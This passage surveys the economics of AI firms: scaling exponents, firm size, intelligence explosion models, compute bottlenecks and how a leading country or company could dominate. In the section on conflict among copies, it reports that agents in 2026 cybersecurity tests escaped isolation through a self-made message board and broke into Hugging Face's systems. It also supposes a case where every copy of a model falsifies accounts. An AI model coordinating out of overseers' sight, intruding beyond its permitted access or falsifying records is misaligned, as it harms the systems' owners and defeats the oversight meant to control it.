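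Market size matters because a firm needs customers to benefit from increasing returns. In the small market, the price falls to zero at 200 units, so no firm there has any use for a million copies. As a market grows, each firm's share shrinks towards zero if the AI's exponent is below 1. If the exponent is above 1, nearly all output comes from firms almost as large as the whole market. Such a firm's workforce can shrink again if coordination keeps improving. With a competence of 5, it needs about 21,000 copies to make a million units at y = 1.05, and about 6,100 at y = 1.2.

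Imas and colleagues assume values of y for AI rather than measure them, and the early experiments they cite put it well below 1. They give good reasons why copies might coordinate better than people, because copies have the same weights, can hand over their complete working state and can pursue a common objective. But these reasons only concern avoiding losses, and a firm that avoided every loss would still only match the same number of copies working independently. For y to exceed 1, the firm would need something like Patel's merging, where each copy's discoveries help all the others. The formula also keeps y the same at every size, so a y that looks greater than 1 among ten copies would have to stay above 1 among ten million. Imas and colleagues say that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent a runaway firm.

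### Larger firms or smaller ones

Economists who agree that AI will make coordination cheaper still disagree about whether firms will grow.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect larger firms because AI could undo Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. In their model, a headquarters and several local managers each decide how much effort to invest before they bargain over the proceeds. If only a café's manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, she should own the ovens too. They are useless to headquarters without her knowledge, and owning them gives her more reason to learn, because she has something to fall back on if the bargaining fails. If software can record what she knows and send it to headquarters, this argument for local ownership no longer holds, and headquarters can gain by coordinating the cafés' decisions. Mrs.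 Fields Cookies did something similar in the 1980s, with a central system that told each shop when to bake and which biscuits to promote.

Headquarters also has to be able to process what it receives. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

Here N is the number of cafés, K is the number headquarters can process, λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on effort, and α is the share of that return a manager could get without headquarters. Suppose there are 21 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process all 21, λ has to exceed 1.22. If it can process only seven, λ has to exceed 3.66. If the chain grows to 210 cafés and headquarters can process 21, λ has to exceed about 12. The prediction therefore depends on processing capacity keeping up with the firm's size. The model also keeps λ the same however many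 cafés there are, so it can explain why one large chain might beat independent cafés, but not why doubling the chain would more than double its output.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some factors will favour local decisions. AI may handle common cases well and rare ones badly, some decisions cannot wait for a signal from a distant data centre, and local managers could gain access to headquarters' knowledge. They expect these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

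Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, see the obstacles to growth as intrinsic to humans, who communicate slowly and mostly dislike work. They add that an AI firm's costs might keep falling as it produces more, because its agents generate data as they work, the firm trains on the data, and every agent gets the improvement. This goes further than human learning only if agents keep improving long after more data would have stopped helping a person. A firm could also grow in scope, by making a wider range of products. If skills learned in one industry carry over to another, and it costs little to keep many kinds of expertise in one firm, an economy of many specialised firms could suddenly become one of a few firms that each span many industries.

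These arguments concern the cost of organising work inside a firm, but AI can also make it cheaper to buy from outside. *Going Headless?* (2026) considers companies that sell AI products for fields such as accounting and law. Their customers used to buy a complete bundle because connecting parts from different suppliers was too much trouble. If an agent can connect them, customers will pay only for the parts it cannot easily assemble, and the companies selling bundles will shrink.

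Klein and Wieczorek, whose company would benefit from a market in specialised agents, expect the effect on firm size to depend on how quickly knowledge changes. Where it is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing, they agree that cheaper monitoring and wider spans of control should produce larger firms. They expect smaller firms in medicine, law and software, where knowledge changes quickly. A specialist supplier can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients, who can drop it if it falls behind, while a large firm has to update many interdependent internal systems. Their argument depends mostly on this last point, because a firm of AI copies could also spread the cost of an update over all its copies. Klein and Wieczorek assume that updates get harder to install as the firm grows, whereas Patel assumes that they reach every copy at once.

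The firm in the Coase example stopped growing at 600 transactions. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a market transaction from 10 to 3 and the starting cost of organising one inside the firm from 4 to 1. The firm shrinks to 200 transactions, even though organising them has become cheaper. If AI also cuts the rise in the organising cost per hundred transactions from 1 to 0.1, the firm grows to 2,000. If that cost doesn't rise at all, nothing stops the firm growing. Dai and Patel are in effect predicting that the rise will disappear, or nearly so. Evidence that AI makes coordination cheaper on average cannot settle whether they are right, because the firm's size depends on how the cost of organising the next transaction changes as the firm grows.

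According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024), how much the AI knows also matters. The paper adds AI to Garicano's model, in which workers refer problems they cannot solve to a specialist. Each firm has one specialist and as many workers as that specialist has time to help. If workers solve a share z of their problems and each referral takes a fraction h of the specialist's time, one specialist can support 1/(h(1−z)) workers.

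In their main example h is one half. Before AI, the best human workers solve about 76% of their problems, and a specialist can support about 8.5 of them. When a basic AI that solves 42.5% becomes cheap and plentiful, the best specialists switch to supervising it, but it needs help so often that each of them can support only about 3.5 copies. The largest firms therefore shrink, and the best human workers become specialists at the head of new small firms. An advanced AI that solves 85% has the opposite effect, because one specialist can support about 13 copies.

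This seems to contradict Imas and colleagues, who find that better task skills leave the best firm size unchanged. The results differ because a worker in Garicano's model who knows more needs less help, so greater competence reduces the need for coordination. Firms in this version have only two layers, so they can't become giant unless the AI almost never needs help. If the AI needs no help 99% of the time, one specialist can support 200 copies, and at 99.9%, one can support 2,000. Ide and Talamàs also measure a firm's size by its output. Their largest firms under a very advanced AI consist of one person supervising copies, so they would be among the smallest in the economy by number of employees.

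### Conflict and error among copies

Several of these arguments rely on copies having no conflicts of interest. Dai says explicitly that the AGIs have to be aligned with the chief executive. Hadfield and Koh compare aligning an agent to writing a contract. A developer, like an employer, cannot specify in advance what an agent should do in every situation, so the developer cannot be sure what the agent is optimising, even if it is certainly optimising something.

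Identical weights do not guarantee identical goals either. If a hospital tells one copy to cut costs and another to shorten waiting times, the two may disagree about hiring a nurse, just as two human managers would. The hospital can tell both to serve its overall interests, but then it has to say how much money a shorter wait is worth, which hospitals have always found difficult.

Copies that cooperate well may also do so against their owner's wishes. Imas and colleagues report that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up their own message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents worked together effectively, but an owner also needs the copies to agree with the owner, which agreement among the copies does not ensure.

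Copies of a model also share its flaws, while flaws in people vary from one person to the next. If each of 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of being someone who would falsify the accounts, about ten would do it, and the other 990 may catch them. If a model has a 1% chance of being one that would falsify the accounts, there is a 99% chance that none of its 1,000 copies would do it and a 1% chance that all of them would, leaving no honest copies to catch them. The expected number of cheats is ten in both cases, but a company is more likely to survive having ten cheats than having a thousand.

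The same applies to honest mistakes. The second proofreader in the earlier example was useful only because she worked independently of the first; an exact copy of the first would miss the same errors and add nothing. Real copies do not behave identically, because a model's output is usually partly random, but they do tend to share blind spots. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors would not average out across an economy that used the same agent everywhere. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse.

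A company could avoid some of this by using several different models, or by training its copies for different jobs. Patel expects plenty of specialised copies anyway. But models with different weights cannot simply swap their internal representations, so a model trained on tax law would have to explain its advice to one trained on engineering. Workers who are more alike misunderstand each other less, but each one also adds less. An AI company could at least choose how similar its workers should be for each job, such as using identical copies to answer customers and different models to check its accounts.

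## Theory: how extra computing power and automated research could compound

Extra computing power might bring superlinear returns even if the copies of a model never communicate. A company that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies, and it can also train a better model, which would make every copy more capable.

### Training once, deploying many times

A company has to pay to train each employee. If it doubles its budget for courses, it can teach 200 people instead of 100, or teach the same 100 twice as much, but not both. An AI company trains its model once, however many copies it runs. Epoch AI derives superlinear returns from this difference and two assumptions.

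Let T be the compute used to train a model and I the compute used to run it. The first assumption is that twice as many copies of the model do twice as much work. Output is then I × g(T), where g(T) is the output per unit of I.

The other assumption is that developers can trade training compute for inference compute. For example, a developer could train a programming model with less compute and have it attempt each problem ten times, keeping a program that passes the tests. Or the developer could train it for longer so that it succeeds at the first attempt. Epoch AI assumes that dividing training compute by x and multiplying inference compute by x^c, where c is a constant, leaves output unchanged. If c is 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute to do the same work. If c is 0.5, it needs about 3.2 times as much.

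Now suppose the company swaps its model for a minimal one, trained with a single unit of compute. That divides training compute by T, so the company has to multiply inference compute by T^c to keep its output the same. It now runs I × T^c units of compute on the minimal model. By the first assumption, a given model's output is proportional to the compute it runs on, so

output = constant × I × T^c.

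Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), so the scaling exponent is 1 + c. If c is 1, output quadruples, because the company runs twice as much inference and each unit produces twice as much. If c is 0.5, output rises about 2.8 times. Any c above zero makes returns superlinear. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, based on its earlier work on the trade-off, but with substantial uncertainty.

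In practice the trade works over only a few orders of magnitude. A model with almost no training can't write a working program however often it tries. But a company can avoid this problem by keeping the two kinds of compute roughly in balance as it grows. Suppose c is 1, and the trade works only while neither kind exceeds ten times the other. A company with one unit of each can increase inference to ten units, which multiplies its output by ten. It can then swap to ten units of training and one of inference without changing its output. If it increases inference to ten units again, it has ten units of each and a hundred times its original output, and it can repeat the process.

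More training can't keep reducing the compute needed per unit of output for ever, because every unit needs some minimum amount. If a model uses a trillion arithmetic operations per word and c is 1, a trillionfold increase in training would cut that to one operation per word, and a further increase would cut it below one, which is impossible. For most tasks, more training presumably stops helping long before that. Epoch AI therefore expects superlinear returns only for some number of doublings, which depends on the task.

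The exponent for revenue can also be lower. If quadrupling the output halves its price, revenue only doubles.

The assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much work leaves out coordination loss. Suppose output grows only as I^a, with a below 1, because copies duplicate work or wait for one another. Output then grows as total compute raised to the power a + c. If a is 0.75 and c is 0.5, that exponent is 1.25. An AI company could therefore lose a lot of output to poor coordination and still have superlinear returns, as long as more training keeps improving its model.

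### When output buys more chips

In Epoch AI's toy economy, AIs make the chips they run on. If K is the stock of chips and q is the fraction of them used for training,

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K.

The first equation gives the rate at which AIs produce new chips, and the second gives the rate at which training compute accumulates. Dividing the first by the chip stock, K, gives the stock's percentage growth rate, (1 − q) × T^c. This rate keeps rising because training compute, T, only increases. If c were zero, better training would not increase chip production, and the chip stock would grow at a constant percentage rate.

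In Epoch AI's example, c is 1, half the chips do training, and K and T both start at 1. The chip stock first doubles after 1.05 units of time, and the next three doublings take 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30. The exact solution becomes infinite at time π, about 3.14, so the model has to stop being true before then. In the equations, T eventually grows as the square root of K, so each doubling of the chip stock raises the growth rate by about 41%. Growth therefore accelerates less sharply than in Epoch AI's informal description, where T doubles whenever K does, which would double the growth rate each time.

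The toy economy reinvests everything, its chips never wear out, and it needs no land, copper or electricity. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a more standard model, in which output is A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is all capital, including the machines that replace workers. Research raises A, but new ideas get harder to find. Estimates for the US economy suggest that doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by about 2^0.32, or 1.25. The exponents add up, so the economy has increasing returns if β is above 0.68. Building an identical second factory should double output, which implies that β should be 1. Even if β is only 0.8, doubling all capital multiplies output by 1.74 with existing technology, and by 2.17 once the extra research has raised A.

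Human economies also have research, but their growth isn't accelerating in this way because extra output no longer produces extra people. Until about 1900 extra output did increase the population, and growth sped up over the centuries. An AI workforce would restore the link between output and the number of workers, since investors can pay for more AI workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that very fast growth is possible without increasing returns. In a second model, with fixed technology and constant returns, the economy grows at a steady rate of more than 30% a year if an AI that replaces one worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save. They put the cost of such an AI at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain does. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough.

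They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Regulation is among the objections they take most seriously, though they doubt that governments could keep up the necessary global coordination. They rightly complain that many people who point to a bottleneck, such as land or energy, never calculate how much it would slow growth. An input that nobody can double lowers β, and the important question for their model is whether β falls below 0.68.

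### When AI does the research

Building a chip factory takes years. A company could improve its AI sooner by having AI systems write better software, which would let it run more of them on the chips it already has, and these could improve the software further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating through this loop without new hardware.

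Whether it would happen depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. This means efficiency = constant × (cumulative research)^r, so r is a scaling exponent with cumulative research as the input.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because researchers have already found the easiest improvements, but two researchers are now writing them. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the number of papers needed triples, doubles or rises by half each time.

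| Efficiency doubling | Researchers | Papers needed triple | Papers needed double | Papers needed rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.0 months | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |
| Second | 2 | 3.0 months | 2.0 months | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 months | 2.0 months | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 6.8 months | 2.0 months | 0.8 months |
| Long-run r | | 0.63 | 1 | 1.71 |

Progress slows if r is below 1, because research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows. When r is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and progress speeds up. In the last column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop this, but nobody knows how far away they are.

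Progress that is slowing can still be fast at first. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, efficiency improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, progress speeds up, and the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Economists usually write the same idea as an equation for the rate at which software efficiency, A, improves:

dA/dt = constant × R^λ × A^(1−φ).

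R is the research done per year. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is the ratio λ/φ. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to efficiency, A, and A's percentage growth rate is a constant times A^(λ−φ). If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7%. If λ stays at 0.6 but φ is 0.75, r is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 10%.

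### What the estimates of r measure

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. The 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the US economy is an estimate of the same ratio, and estimates for software are higher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of published papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures it by the number of staff at AI companies, and collects the earlier estimates for comparison.

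| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, citing Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Forethought also cites central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1.

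The inputs are hard to measure. A count of papers on language misses ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a feature of today's language models inspired by work on computer vision. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academics, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly. Including them would reduce the measured growth in effort and so raise r.

Including compute in the measure of research effort can instead lower r. Ho and Whitfill also try a measure based on OpenAI, whose spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year while its staff grew about 2.3-fold. They give compute two thirds of the weight. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year over a similar period, so r is roughly 0.96. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would fall to about 0.8 with this measure. The choice between reasonable measures of input can therefore determine whether r is above or below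 1.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

These calculations treat a researcher as a unit of effort. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Weak researchers may be unable to do certain tasks at all, however many of them there are.

If research needs every task in fixed proportions and people still have to do a tenth of the work, progress can be at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Tadepalli therefore says an explosion requires both that AI becomes cheaper to run fast enough, which is the usual condition on r, and that the share of work only people can do shrinks fast enough.

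To estimate the second, Tadepalli uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. On these figures, doubling cumulative research raises the ceiling set by human work about elevenfold, although a doubling would be enough. Tadepalli derives the 60% from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR timed, and so assumes that the longest research projects follow the same pattern.

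Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and the efficiency condition was the harder one to meet in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges cover only the published evidence. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than everything else combined.

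AI could also be good at improving only some parts of the software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect it to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one, efficiency can at most double. Progress would then speed up briefly and stall. They add that AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, so software efficiency would accelerate but economic output would not.

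### Experiments that need chips

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a million AI researchers share the same chips, they may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which research is proportional to compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3). With a fixed stock of chips, eight times as many researchers then do only twice as much research. This divides r by three, so their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1.

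If labour can't fully make up for missing compute, there is also an absolute limit on speed. A common formula is

research = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, each input is essential. With ρ at −0.2 and a fixed amount of compute, even unlimited labour can speed up research by a factor of only 2^5 = 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the maximum speed-up at about 30 times for this value of ρ. That limit would prevent endless acceleration, but could still allow decades of progress in a year or so.

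Nobody has a good measurement of ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of this kind of formula. Their results ranged from labour and compute being good substitutes to companies needing them in fixed proportions.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, the number of experiments grows along with the number of researchers, and r does not need to be lowered. This argument works for small experiments, but it fails if researchers learn something useful only from models close to the size of the largest ones, because those keep getting bigger.

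Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. They also give an extreme example in which capability equals T × the smaller of A and T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability unless training compute also grows.

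Training a new model can also take months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when research is otherwise very fast, the length of this development cycle limits how quickly improvements can build on each other. More efficient training would shorten the cycle, but only if developers don't use the savings to train larger models.

### Research that has to happen in order

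As in Brooks's software projects, some steps in research can't start until others finish, even with unlimited chips. Suppose a project needs 30 experiments, each of which takes a day and depends on the result of the one before. The project takes 30 days whether it has ten researchers or ten million.

The equation for r leaves this out, so with enough researchers progress can be arbitrarily fast, whatever the value of λ. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds that implausible. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring more engineers, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trying every possibility at once wouldn't help either, because there are too many. A model with 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1, would have 2^(10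 trillion) possible versions.

Trammell adds another input to the model, called parallelisation technology. It includes anything that helps researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates a team of agents. The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel.

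If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition on r still applies. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the software, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but won't make growth accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out on fixed inputs.

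Copies of an AI system may be much easier to coordinate than people, so Trammell thinks automation could bring a large one-off increase in the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. But copies also share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

This objection seems stronger than the general observation that ideas get harder to find, which r already reflects. Historical data can't settle it, because the number of human researchers has never grown a thousandfold in a year. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

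### How strong the software loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and assume r is 1. Across past models, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) has added about 6.5 points to the index. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the loop sustains itself when each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

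Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that using Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gain, which would make the true figure even lower.

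But 9% is an average, and they believe the effect of each point is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, and the loop would already be above the threshold. The calculation suggests that progress was not sustaining itself over the period as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the most recent models.

### Several loops at once

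Most objections to a software explosion assume a fixed stock of chips. But AI could also design better chips and earn money to pay for more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops that seem more likely to work are also slower, because they depend on factories.

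Feedback loops that are each too weak to produce explosive growth can produce it together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one helps the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

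The condition depends on how much a 1% higher level of technology in one sector raises the yearly improvement in that sector and in each of the others. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.8% and in chips by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises it by 0.8% in chips and 0.3% in software. Growth in either sector alone would slow, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%. This is more than the 1% rise in technology, so the growth rate goes up. For larger networks, the test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects is above 1, and in this example it is 1.1.

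Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't change this conclusion if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The 5% is surprisingly small, since most work outside software could still depend on people. But the six-year estimate depends on current trends continuing far beyond anything observed, and Trammell's limit on parallel work could delay the singularity.

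The same arithmetic applies to companies that learn from one another. If each of two labs has an effect of 0.8 on its own progress and 0.3 on the other's, neither can sustain accelerating progress alone, but the pair can. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches this conclusion for research organisations in general. A whole field can therefore have superlinear returns while every organisation in it has diminishing returns, which would give no single lab a reason to take over the others.

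### From a lead to dominance

When the gains do stay with whoever makes them, accelerating growth rewards size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from countries whose output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t),

where Y₀ is output at the start. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose a leader starts with an output of 60 and a follower with 40, and k is 0.001. The leader grows at 6% a year to begin with and the follower at 4%.

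| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both had grown at the same steady rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 60%. Here the leader comes to dominate without taking anything from the follower, whose output nearly triples.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Based on Britain's rise in the industrial revolution, Forethought thinks a lead in AI might take the United States to about 70%. It also notes that the United States and its allies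 together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. The machines that print advanced chips come from the Dutch company ASML, and rebuilding such industries at home would be expensive. But a leading country might accept the cost if growth were fast enough to make up for it soon. It could also separate from other economies gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms of trade.

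The spread of technology is a more serious problem for the argument. A follower can copy what a leader had to discover, as China and Japan did in the twentieth century and as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with American methods for training reasoning models. If copying were immediate, both countries would have the same technology. The leader's larger research effort would then speed up the follower's growth as much as its own, and the gap between them would stop widening.

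Selling AI services could spread technology even faster. American AI systems might tell workers in German factories how to build robots, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc outgrowing authoritarian countries by extending today's controls on chip exports.

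A single company could more easily keep its technology to itself, but it would start from a much smaller base. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Suppose a company had a monopoly on the best AI, acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before its rivals caught up. To overtake everyone else, it would need that capital to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after the arrival of AGI. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. According to a later note to the essay, the scenario is more plausible than that suggests, because a software explosion might come first and leave the company with much better AI to build its factories.

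## Experiments that add computing power to a model

Epoch AI's case for superlinear returns assumes that extra training keeps making each copy of a model more productive. Many experiments have measured how extra compute affects a single model, and their exponents range from about 0.05 to above 1, depending mostly on which output the researchers chose to measure.

### How prediction error falls

To find a scaling law, researchers train dozens or hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then test each one on text it has not seen. They usually measure the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1 means about 37%. They then fit a curve to the results and extend it to predict the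 loss of models that nobody has trained yet.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted

loss = (constant / compute)^0.050.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted what became known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they built with it:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. DeepMind put it at about 1.69. The rest of the loss is the reducible error. Halving a loss of 3 takes about a million times as much compute under OpenAI's law, but it is impossible under DeepMind's, because 1.5 is less than E.

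Training compute is proportional to N × D. If a developer splits it optimally between a larger model and more text, the reducible error is proportional to 1/compute^b, where b = αβ/(α+β). DeepMind's estimates of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β make b about 0.154, so halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 91 times as much compute. That would lower a loss of 2.09 to 1.89. Halving the reducible error again would take about 8,300 times the original compute.

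*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) lists two later sets of estimates, one from Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) and one from Merrill and colleagues (2026), who fitted three families of models separately. The last two columns follow from α and β.

| Fit | α | β | b | Compute needed to halve reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 91 times |
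| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.180 | 47 times |
| Merrill and colleagues, 2026, family 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.114 | 430 times |
| Merrill and colleagues, 2026, family 2 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.112 | 480 times |
| Merrill and colleagues, 2026, family 3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.101 | 960 times |

The newest fits look worse, but they are weak evidence that returns have fallen since 2022. The results depend on the text and the type of model, and a small error in estimating E changes the other constants. On this measure of output, every fit gives an exponent far below 1.

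A scaling law also describes only one way of building and using a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported an early projection of the share of AI-written computer programs that would pass their tests. The share would rise from about 65% to 75% if the computing budget grew from $10 million to $100 million, and would reach only 90% at a trillion dollars. Users had already beaten those figures by finding better ways to use existing models.

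In *The Scaling Paradox*, written for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord asks why such poor returns impressed anyone. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, needing 70 times the resources for each noticeable improvement would count as failure. Ord answers that AI progress is impressive per year but not per unit of resources. Developers were increasing training compute about fourfold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, though without improving the exponent. Together these amount to a twelvefold annual increase in effective compute, enough to reach DeepMind's 91-fold increase in less than two years. AI companies also had room to spend much more, since they had started from small budgets and the potential market might be half of all human labour.

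### Training compared with thinking time

Developers can also add compute after a model has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. After training, the developer can let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before each answer, which uses more inference compute.

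Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares inference with RL training, using OpenAI's published charts of its o1 model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL training. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL training increased 10,000-fold.

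These figures imply a value of 0.5 for c, the rate at which inference can replace training in Epoch AI's derivation. If 10,000 times the training is worth 100 times the inference, then 10,000^c = 100. The scaling exponent, 1 + c, would be 1.5. So returns on training and inference together can be superlinear even if the return on training alone is poor.

This value of c is very rough, because the derivation uses all training compute and Ord's comparison covers only RL. In Ord's illustration, tenfold more RL raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute already used for predicting text, and has the same effect as tripling inference compute. That is a threefold saving in inference for 9% more training, which makes c about 13. Once RL uses as much compute as the earlier training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and c is about 0.65. It approaches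 0.5 only when RL makes up nearly all of the training. For the earlier stage, Ord cites estimates that 100 times the training has the same effect as about 1,000 times the inference, which would make c 1.5.

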